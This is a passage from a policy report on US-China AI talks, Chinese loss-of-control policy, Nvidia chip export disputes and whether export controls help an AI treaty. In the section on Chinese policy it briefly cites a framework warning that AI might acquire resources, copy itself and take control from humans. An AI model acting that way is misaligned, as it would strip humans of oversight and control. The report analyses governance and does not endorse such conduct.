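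Since September, the clearest official account has come from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. He said in November that the governments expected to compare ways of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). By 17 November, the next round had not yet taken place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Trump had left for Asia on 16 November, expecting to meet Xi for the third time that year.

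Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the current relationship allows. But the results resemble part of MIRI's suggested route to a treaty, in which the two countries would first start tracking their own chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Washington and Beijing have agreed on the channel without publicly taking the earlier steps, and neither has offered to give notice of training runs.

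### Loss of control in Chinese policy

Chinese leaders usually speak about human control of AI rather than extinction. In Washington, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". China had used similar words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, so Xi's statement was not a concession to Trump.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a more technical document that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, goes further by warning that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A second version in September 2025 added preventing loss of control to its principles and linked the danger to human survival. On paper, the Chinese document is closer to the researchers' warnings than the New Delhi summit declaration or the White House's legislative framework of March 2026.

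However, the framework does not bind companies. China's compulsory rules deal mainly with what AI services show the public, and none of the three Chinese companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework had done so by late 2025. By the four-stage test, loss of control has reached the text stage in China, but there is hardly any duty to guard against it. Chinese officials also use "controllable" to describe technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, so a policy of controllable AI can mean building more AI at home rather than pausing development.

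### Chip exports and the Nvidia dispute

The United States first restricted sales of AI chips to China in 2022 to preserve a military and economic lead. The open letters about extinction came a year later, so the warnings did not cause the policy. Trump has since changed the rules several times. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* recounts that his administration announced a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and lifted it in July. In December he approved sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, but did not allow sales of the newest Blackwell chips.

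By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China.

The dispute in November concerned chips that Chinese companies could get indirectly. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it.

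The scandal also exposed a disagreement inside the administration. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

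A week earlier, on 16 November, the department had issued a rule on rented computing power. Under the rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. They also need licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and must check who owns a data centre's customers. Officials will judge applications case by case, and existing data centres have 90 days to comply, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

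The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). MIRI wants to monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s. A Chinese company that rented slightly less than the American limit could, in about a month, complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI would allow anyone. The rule may slow Chinese competitors at the frontier, but it wasn't designed to prevent dangerous training and doesn't restrict training by American companies.

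Congress may tighten the controls further in the annual defence bill. According to Lau and colleagues, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Other proposals would track exported chips and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

### Whether chip controls help a treaty

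Supporters of a treaty have good reasons to favor export controls. The controls rely on the same narrow supply chain that inspectors would need, and they force companies to keep records of who has which chips. MIRI's draft would deny chips to countries that refuse to join. If China could buy or make as many chips as it wanted, it would have less reason to negotiate, and inspectors would later have to count a larger and more scattered stock. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) says Beijing wants to forestall new controls, which suggests Washington could offer to relax its controls in return for limits on training.

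Opponents argue that the export controls speed up the race. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms have worked harder on their own chips since 2022, and that Huawei has made significant progress. Asia Times (2026) describes a Chinese consensus that more restrictions will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. Chips made entirely in China would be much harder for foreigners to count. The controls may also convince Beijing that any American proposal to limit AI is another attempt to hold China back.

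The evidence for this second view is mixed. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and when Trump allowed H20 sales again in 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration told Chinese firms not to buy them. Beijing would probably have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls, though more slowly. The effect on trust is harder to dismiss, because the United States is asking China to discuss shared risks while trying to stay ahead of it.

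The controls also show how difficult a treaty would be to verify. Restricted chips have reached Chinese users even though the United States, where Nvidia is based, has enforced the controls for years. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that some of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Better tracking would help a future treaty body, and Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. These measures let Americans look for chips abroad, but a treaty would also require the United States to let Chinese inspectors count the chips in Texas and Virginia, which it has not offered to do.
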